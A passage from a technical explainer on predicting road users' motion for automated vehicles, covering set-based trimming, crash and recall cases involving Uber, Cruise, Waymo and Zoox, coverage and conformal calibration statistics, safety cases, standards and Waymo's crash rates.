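If the front of a 12 m truck can be at most 80 m ahead, its rear can be at most 68 m ahead, and the car behind it can be no further ahead than that. This holds whatever the truck driver does, so the algorithm needs no model of how one driver influences the other. The algorithm works through a queue from front to back.

The algorithm trims the follower's set only while the order of the vehicles is certain. Before a fork, it stops trimming when the leader's set reaches the point where the lanes separate, because the two vehicles could then take different branches. Where lanes merge, it starts trimming only once the leader has certainly passed the merging point and no possible position of the follower lies ahead of it.

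In one simulated example, a stationary obstacle blocks the ego vehicle's lane on a rural road, and a truck approaches in the other lane at 8.3 m/s, followed by a car at 28 m/s. On a snowy road, where all vehicles can accelerate at no more than 2.5 m/s², the ego vehicle can verify an overtaking manoeuvre only after trimming the car's set. On a good road, where the limit is 8 m/s², trimming removes little more than the length of the truck, because the truck could speed up and make room. At a simulated junction, trimming gives the ego vehicle over 100 m² of extra safe area after 5 s and allows it to cross.

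Koschi and Althoff found no benefit from trimming the predicted sets on roads with several lanes in the same direction, where following vehicles can overtake. They recommend trimming only when computing time is left over, since the untrimmed sets are already safe.

Trimming also relies on the rule that drivers stay out of the oncoming lane. If the car behind the truck pulls out to overtake, the software drops the rule and restores the area in front of the truck. By then the ego vehicle may already be passing the obstacle in the truck's lane, following a plan it could verify only because the software had removed that area.

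## What do crashes and recalls show about wrong predictions?

On public roads, a wrong prediction usually becomes known only if it leads to a collision. Two US agencies publish documents about such collisions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and determines their probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and receives companies' recall reports. When a company owns its whole fleet, a recall is often a software update it has already installed.

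### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 m from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel, hit and killed her at 39 mph (17 m/s). The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records in detail what the software predicted.

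The software classified each detected object and assigned it a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. An unknown object had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay still. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict from their velocity that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

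| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
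| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software planned to steer around her 1.5 s before impact. By 1.2 s before impact this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had also programmed the software to hold back braking for 1 s in such an emergency. The software ordered a gradual slowdown only 0.2 s before impact.

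The NTSB attributes the wrong predictions to the system's changing classification of the pedestrian and to a design that did not consider jaywalking. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, so the behaviour was foreseeable. However, the NTSB gives the probable cause of the crash as the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

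Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, and to brake immediately in an emergency. When Uber simulated the crash with a newer version, the software recognized the pedestrian at 88 m and braked more than 4 s before the original moment of impact. The new version also classified her correctly, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of better prediction.

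### A bending bus and a pickup towed backwards

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, in San Francisco. The taxi was traveling at about 10 mph (4.5 m/s), according to The Robot Report. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the taxi detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section blocked its view of the front one. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. When the bus slowed down, the taxi braked too late. Two days after the crash, Cruise installed new software on all 300 affected vehicles, but the report does not explain how the new version predicts the motion of such buses.

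In the second case, two Waymo taxis hit the same pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A taxi approaching in that lane hit the pickup at low relative speed. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later the second taxi hit the pickup too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the software may have mispredicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup.

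Waymo does not disclose where the software expected the pickup to go. One guess is that it expected the pickup to travel in the direction it was pointing and so leave the lane. Waymo updated its 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. The second collision also shows why engineers should not treat wrong predictions within a fleet as independent. All the cars run the same software, so if one mispredicts a situation, another car that meets the same situation probably will too.

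### Manoeuvres that other drivers did not make

On 3 June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph (18 m/s), well above the 25 mph limit, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the junction. The other car went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Cruise suspended such left turns and reintroduced them gradually after a software update.

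The other car's speed was a reason to doubt the prediction. With a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², a car at 18 m/s needs a turning radius of about 40 m, far more than a right turn at most city junctions allows, so the other car would have had to brake hard before turning.

In Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, a car crept out of a driveway towards the lane of an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would pull out, so the robotaxi slowed down and steered right (Claims Journal, 2025). The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi crashed into it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction". Zoox found that such a prediction could cause a collision only at speeds above 40 mph, and it kept its driverless vehicles off faster roads until it had updated the software.

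Wrongly predicting danger can also cause a collision. Zoox (2025) acknowledges that the software of one of its test vehicles "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked unnecessarily hard in San Francisco on 28 April 2024. A motorcycle then ran into the vehicle from behind. Uber had added its 1 s delay to prevent this kind of braking.

### A child between queued cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The taxi was approaching in the other lane at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). It braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

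Waymo told reporters that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, according to KBAR's *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school*. The company's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists a speed of 6 mph (2.7 m/s). The NTSB's preliminary account does not identify prediction as a factor. NHTSA asks more broadly in its *ODI Resume* (2026) whether the taxi was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

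### Would predicted sets have contained the true motion?

None of the investigators considered this question, so the answers are inferences from the facts they published. The table uses the same limits as Koschi and Althoff, and its last column assumes that the software never relaxes a traffic rule.

| Case | Set from physical limits | Set that also assumes traffic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in Tempe | Contains her | Misses her |
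| Articulated bus | Contains it | Contains it |
| Towed pickup | Contains it, unless the steering limit removes ground beside it | Probably misses it |
| Car in the right-turn lane | Contains it | Misses it |
| Car at the driveway | Contains it | Contains it |
| Child in Santa Monica | Contains her only if it includes hidden pedestrians who can run | Misses her |

The pedestrian in Tempe walked at about 1.7 m/s, judging by the lane widths, which is within the limit of 2 m/s. Her predicted set would therefore have contained her even if the software had not classified her or measured her velocity. At 2.6 s before impact, the software classified her as a stationary bicycle. A disc centred on her position at that moment and growing at 2 m/s would have reached the SUV's path in about 1.5 s, before the SUV did. The SUV was about 50 m away and needed 29 m to stop at 7 m/s², so a planner that avoided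 the set could have stopped in time.

Arizona law prohibited the pedestrian from crossing there and required her to yield to vehicles. If the software had treated this law as a fixed limit, the set would have ended short of the SUV's lane and missed her. The forecaster did miss her, because it had no goal for jaywalking.

The method of Koschi and colleagues would probably have done better if the software had recognized her as a pedestrian. It adds a strip across the road once a pedestrian is well into the road, and she was already 3 m from the kerb when the sensors detected her. But if the software had taken her for a stationary car in the next lane, the safe-gap rule would have assumed that this car would not pull out less than 45 m in front of the SUV. A classification error can therefore make a predicted set wrong, just as it can make a forecast wrong.

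Koschi and Althoff's algorithm excludes the ground beside a car from its prediction because wheels cannot roll sideways, a limit they attribute partly to physics. But a tow truck can drag a vehicle at an angle to its own body, so with realistic steering values the algorithm might exclude ground that the towed pickup was about to cover. The algorithm also rules out reversing, and the pickup was moving tail first. The software would drop that restriction once it measured the backward motion.

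At the driveway, a prediction based on the traffic rule would have been right, because the other driver did yield. A set based on physical limits would have included both stopping and pulling out, so it would have ruled out swerving into the space where the car stopped. In the left-turn case, the planner would have had to check the sets before starting the turn, and then wait, because a set containing both possible paths would not have been enough once the Cruise car was in the middle of the junction.

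In Santa Monica, the software would have needed a phantom pedestrian in the gap between two queued cars. Koschi and Althoff's algorithm places one there only if the map marks the gap as a walking area. Such phantoms would slow traffic severely. If a phantom can already be moving at 2 m/s and is 1 m from the taxi's path, the taxi must be able to stop within 0.5 s. With a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 8 m/s², it could drive at no more than 1.6 m/s. A child running at 3 m/s would still leave the set predicted for the phantom.

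A calibrated forecast might have helped most at the Las Vegas driveway. If half of the drivers who creep out like this then stop, the forecast gives stopping a probability of 50%, and any region with 95% probability has to include it. Calibration guarantees much less for rare behaviour. Cruise counted one such collision in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, so regions could miss that driver's path and still reach 99.99% coverage. If one in 100 objects labelled as vehicles is a person crossing, a calibrated forecast for that label can give crossing a probability of 1%, and a 95% region can exclude it.

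### Failures to detect, classify or brake

The Tempe crash had several causes besides wrong prediction. The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but classification, braking and human supervision also failed. Even with such a late prediction, braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 s before the crash would have reduced the impact speed from 17 m/s to about 8 m/s if the brakes could have reached that level at once, which Uber's limits did not allow. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its emergency braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them, assuming ideal sensors.

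Many recalls have little to do with prediction:

- Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of November that year concerned the software that detects whether a collision has happened.
- Zoox improved how its vehicles track nearby people after a robotaxi started to move beside a fallen scooter rider in May 2025, as Claims Journal (2025) reports.
- Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles in June 2026 because they could enter closed freeway construction zones, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Days after California barred its robotaxis from freeways, the company filed two recalls concerning closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct the traffic, as The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes.
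- Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns software that may not detect heavy smoke.

Larger sets around other road users would not have corrected these faults.

Some cases fit more than one category. Cruise (2024) identified eight collisions that may be related to unexpected braking, and reduced the risk by changing perception, prediction and planning. Even the bus collision, which Cruise calls a prediction error, began when the car lost sight of the bus's front section.

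### Few cases, selected by their outcome

The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed only two completed and two ongoing investigations on 20 April 2026. Most other accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in how they describe a fault. Of the collisions discussed above, only the one in Tempe has a public record of successive predictions. Waymo entered "not reported" as the cause in its recall report on the towed pickup. NHTSA closed its investigation of Zoox's hard braking based partly on data from Zoox.

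These documents also cannot show how often predictions are wrong, because a wrong prediction that does no harm rarely leads to a recall. Misses on real roads may be much more common than collisions, as they were in the simulations by Dong and colleagues.

Judging the methods in hindsight also favours the sets, because it is easy to choose limits that contain a motion one already knows. To compare the methods fairly, companies would have to run each one on all their recorded drives, including the uneventful ones, and count both the misses and the unnecessary braking.

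## How much safety does coverage establish?

Suppose a company ran a predictor on all its recorded drives and found that 95% of road users stayed inside their predicted sets. To judge how safe the car is, the company would have to work out how many of the misses could end in a collision and compare the result with how often human drivers crash.

### From a miss to a collision

Call each meeting with another road user an encounter. Let M be the event that the person leaves the predicted set, and let A be the event that the ego vehicle fails to avoid the ground that a correct set would cover, perhaps because its sensors overlooked the person or because no safe plan existed. If neither happens, the two cannot touch. Every collision therefore involves M or A, and

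P(collision) ≤ P(M) + P(A).

If sensing is correct and the vehicle follows a plan that avoids the set, then P(A) = 0, so the probability of a collision is at most the probability of a miss.

The actual probability of a collision is P(M) multiplied by the share of misses that lead to one. That share is usually small because a collision requires four things to happen together. The person must leave the set on the side where the car is about to drive, and must reach the car's path while the car is there. The sensors must detect this too late for a new plan to help, and the person must fail to step back. If these conditions held in turn in 1 in 4, 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 5 of the remaining cases (invented figures), 1 miss in 2,000 would cause a collision.

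The share of misses that end in a collision also depends on the planner. A planner that selects the fastest permitted trajectory will often take the car along the edge of a predicted set. If the car passes 5 cm outside the set, it hits a pedestrian who leaves the set by 10 cm at the wrong moment, but with an extra metre of clearance it would not. Two cars with identical sets and coverage can therefore have very different collision rates.

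### Fifty misses in a thousand encounters

With 95% coverage, the expected number of misses in 1,000 separate encounters is 50. Coverage alone does not rule out that every miss causes a collision.

Human drivers do far better than that. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), US police reported 1,676,700 crashes that injured but did not kill anyone, over 3.29 trillion vehicle miles. That is 0.51 crashes per million miles. But many of these crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the fair comparison for one automated car is the rate at which an individual vehicle gets into a crash. The National Safety Council lists an official estimate of 3,074,500 vehicles in these crashes, which gives 0.93 per million miles.

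To compare this with coverage, we must assume a number of encounters per mile. We use ten, counting only people whose predicted sets could reach the car's path. The number would be higher in a city centre and lower on a country road.

| Coverage per encounter | Misses per million miles | Misses per injury crash needed to match the US average |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500,000 | 540,000 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 11,000 |
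| 99.99% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 99.9999% | 10 | 11 |

A car with 95% coverage matches the average US vehicle's injury crash rate only if at most one miss in 540,000 causes an injury crash. A good planner that corrects itself many times a second may well meet this requirement, but the coverage guarantee contributes almost nothing to the argument that it does. With 100 encounters per mile, each number in the last two columns would be ten times as large.

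### A million calibration cases

For a miss rate of one in a million per encounter, the formula for the smallest conformal calibration set gives

K ≥ (1 − 0.000001) / 0.000001 = 999,999.

The cases must be exchangeable, and the radius is then the largest error among them. Even this rate allows ten misses per million miles, about 11 times the rate at which US vehicles are involved in injury crashes. For the bound alone to match the crash rate, without arguing that some misses are harmless, the miss rate would have to be one in 10.7 million, which requires at least 10.7 million cases.

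A large fleet can record a million encounters quickly. At ten encounters per mile, that takes 100,000 miles, and Waymo drives millions of miles a week. Engineers can also run a new forecaster on old recordings, whereas they have to restart road testing after a major software change.

Making the recordings good enough is harder. Twenty people who cross together at one traffic light are not twenty independent cases, and a million encounters from one dry summer do not represent a winter. At such low miss rates, errors in the recordings also matter. If the tracking software confuses two pedestrians once in a million encounters and one of them seems to jump 30 m, the radius becomes about 30 m. Someone would have to inspect the most extreme cases by hand, and removing the wrong ones would invalidate the guarantee.

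As with smaller calibration sets, the minimum number of cases gives the intended miss rate only on average. An engineer who uses the largest error needs about three million cases to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is no higher than one in a million.

### What remains to be measured after a proof

Set-based verification needs no failure rate. If all its premises hold, the ego vehicle causes no collision, however many encounters it has. But on a real road any premise can fail, so

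P(collision caused by the ego vehicle) ≤ P(premise 1 fails) + P(premise 2 fails) + …

The proof depends on assumptions, so a safety claim also needs evidence of how often they fail. Pek and Althoff, for example, assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. They cannot prove this assumption with geometry, so someone has to measure how often it is false.

Measuring how often people exceed the assumed limits on their motion takes as much data as testing coverage directly. Showing with 95% confidence that people exceed the limits in fewer than one in a million encounters requires about three million independent encounters without a violation. On the drives near Munich, the software had to raise the acceleration limit for about 300 in every million motorized vehicles, although many of these cases were measurement errors.

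The proof still makes the evidence easier to gather. Tyre tests can establish an upper limit on how hard any car can brake or swerve on a given surface, whoever is driving, and this limit requires no recorded traffic. Different teams can test the premises separately. Much of the evidence also stays valid when the company replaces its planner, but evidence about rules such as yielding does not, because it depends on how people react to the car.

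A conformal guarantee depends on assumptions, including exchangeability and correct detection. The probability that the prediction set misses the road user's actual motion is therefore at most the chosen failure rate δ plus the probability that one of these assumptions fails.

### Faults that neither method covers

Some faults add to the risk whichever way engineers compute the sets:

- *Undetected people.* The software computes no set for a person it has overlooked. Phantom road users do not help with someone in plain view whom the software fails to detect.
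- *Misclassification.* If the software labels a pedestrian as a car, it applies the wrong limits or the wrong forecast.
- *Delays.* At 10 m/s, a car travels 1 m during a delay of 0.1 s that the check did not allow for.
- *Map errors.* If a lane is missing from the map, the software may remove ground that a driver is about to use.
- *Tracking error.* A car that can brake at only 2 m/s² on ice, when its plan assumed 4 m/s², needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s instead of 12.5 m.
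- *Software faults.* A mistake in the code that compares the plan with the sets can let an unsafe plan through, however good the sets are.

Engineers can include some of these sources of error in the calculation. They can enlarge the predicted sets to allow for known delays, and the errors recorded for calibration already contain ordinary sensor noise. But if the system overlooks a person, it produces no forecast for that person that could be scored, and engineers learn of the omission only from another source, such as a roadside camera.

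Better prediction barely lowers the bound when another term in the sum is much larger. Suppose the sensors overlook a relevant person in 10 of every million encounters, and a person leaves the predicted set in one of every million. The bound is then 11 per million. Making departures from the set ten times rarer lowers it only to 10.1, while halving the detection failures lowers it to 6.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

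A safety case is an argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence.

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) compares three sources of safety evidence. Formal methods can cover every situation within a mathematical model and are cheap to repeat after a software change, but their models are the least realistic. Simulation is good at finding rare, dangerous situations but needs many samples to cover a wide range of them. Road tests are realistic but expensive, and they seldom come close to a collision. Zhao and colleagues also warn that high test mileage can be deceptive if most of it comes from the same quiet highways.

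Suppose a company wants to argue that its car will be in at most one injury crash per million miles because of wrong predictions. It could divide the work as follows:

1. Prove that the verifier approves only plans that avoid the sets and end in a safe state.
2. Measure how often people leave the sets in recorded traffic. If nobody does in 30,000 independent encounters, the miss rate is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence.
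3. Simulate misses and count how many cause an injury. If none of 3,000 independent simulations does, the share is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.
4. Measure detection failures, braking and delays separately, on test tracks and with independent sensors, and add their contribution to the total.
5. After release, keep counting misses and crashes, and withdraw the software if they exceed the limits.

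With ten encounters per mile, the second and third results give

10 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000 per mile.

A direct test would need three million miles without an injury crash, or about 30 million encounters. Splitting one very rare event into two less rare ones reduces the number of recorded encounters needed to 30,000. Because either limit could be wrong, confidence in their product is about 90% rather than 95%.

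The simulated share is the weakest part of this argument. If the recordings contain no misses, the engineers have to invent them, and the share depends on which misses they invent. A thousand simulated pedestrians who drift 20 cm out of their sets will lead to fewer injuries than a thousand who sprint in front of the car. The simulation must also use the planner that the company will release, because a planner that drives closer to the sets turns more misses into collisions.

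Reconstructed crashes are less open to this choice. Waymo simulated its software in fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second figure is more relevant to prediction, because in those simulations the other driver has already done something dangerous. It comes from unusually severe situations, so it does not show how often a car can avoid a crash after a prediction miss in general.

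### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality, is the standard that applies most closely to wrong predictions. Zhao and colleagues explain that the older ISO 26262 deals with components that fail, while many dangers of automated driving arise when nothing has failed. For example, a pedestrian may run outside a correctly computed set. ISO 21448 aims to minimize the unsafe outcomes of both known and unknown scenarios. Zhao and colleagues call this goal qualitative. Coverage data can help show progress towards it, but it sets no coverage rate.

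Under UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, developers argue in a safety case that the vehicle's prediction of other road users is good enough, and they choose and defend the measure of success. IEEE 2846 lists the minimum assumptions developers must make about how other road users behave, but it also sets no rate at which those assumptions must hold.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two texts that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. One is UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of vehicles from cars to buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The other is a Global Technical Regulation. Its proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), required the following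 of manufacturers: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after vehicles enter service.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum's co-chair for automated driving said the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Under such rules, manufacturers must show that other people's behaviour does not create an unreasonable risk, but they have considerable freedom in how they show it. Measured coverage could be part of that evidence, but a compulsory coverage rate would fit badly with this approach. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the regulations a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

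An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its test requires the car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h (1.4 m/s). This is an ordinary walking pace, well below the 2.0 m/s that Koschi and Althoff allow for, so a car could pass the test even if its predictor missed everyone who runs.

A 2022 EU regulation requires fully automated vehicles to cope with reasonably foreseeable critical situations in the area they are approved for. Germany's 2021 law on automated driving, which Zhao and colleagues quote, requires an accident prevention system designed to avoid and reduce damage. Both state what the vehicle must achieve but set no required rate of correct predictions. Zhao and colleagues criticize existing rules that require testing only "a number of scenarios that are critical".

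US federal rules put more weight on what happens after release. A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. The crash reports also omit cases where a person leaves a predicted set but no crash occurs.

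### What 271 million driverless miles show

According to Waymo's analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo gives the rates as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, and human drivers would have had about 1,023.

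The human figure is about four times the national average of 0.93 because it excludes freeways, gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and includes an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to police. Without the estimate for unreported crashes, the reduction would be roughly 74%.

An independent IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found much the same. The researchers read each crash report and kept only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The difference in police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

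Waymo also divides injury crashes by type, regardless of who was at fault.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With motorcycles | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles, side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

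Waymo's cars did best at junctions and around pedestrians, where they must respond to other people's choices. Almost half of their remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often, so in most of these crashes another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. Legal safety does not cover a driver who follows too closely, so even a perfect set-based verifier could fail to prevent many of these crashes.

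The crash totals are strong evidence that the whole service injures fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets, but they do not measure how good its predictions are. At ten encounters per mile, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is one in about 15 million encounters. For every injury crash, there would be 750,000 misses if 5% of people left their predicted regions, and 15 if one person in a million did. Either miss rate is compatible with the same crash total, and some of the crashes probably involved no wrong prediction. An automated system that is never drunk or distracted by a phone, never speeds and brakes quickly can have few crashes even with mediocre predictions. The total also reflects the work of remote staff who help when a car gets stuck.

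Driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This probably explains only a small part of the 82% reduction, because Waymo found the same reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. At the national rate, vehicles that drove 271.3 million miles would be involved in only four or five fatal crashes. That is too few to draw a conclusion about deaths, and Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to show a difference.

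Crash totals also give little warning of new problems. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. Nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so a count of injury crashes would leave these events out. The state regulator still called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", Sataua reports.

Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may not apply to the present system. Waymo combines the miles from all releases because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. At the old crash rate, a new release would be expected to have three or four injury crashes in 5 million miles. It would have seven or more, twice the expected number, about 5% of the time by chance.

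Misses would reveal a change much sooner than crashes would. If people left their predicted sets in one of every 10,000 encounters, the fleet would record about 100 misses in 100,000 miles. If a new release or a new city doubled the rate, the count would rise to about 200, far more than would be likely by chance. Before its cars drive with a new release, Waymo argues in a safety case that the release is safe enough. It later uses crash totals to check that process. A published miss rate would let outsiders check the predictions in the same way.
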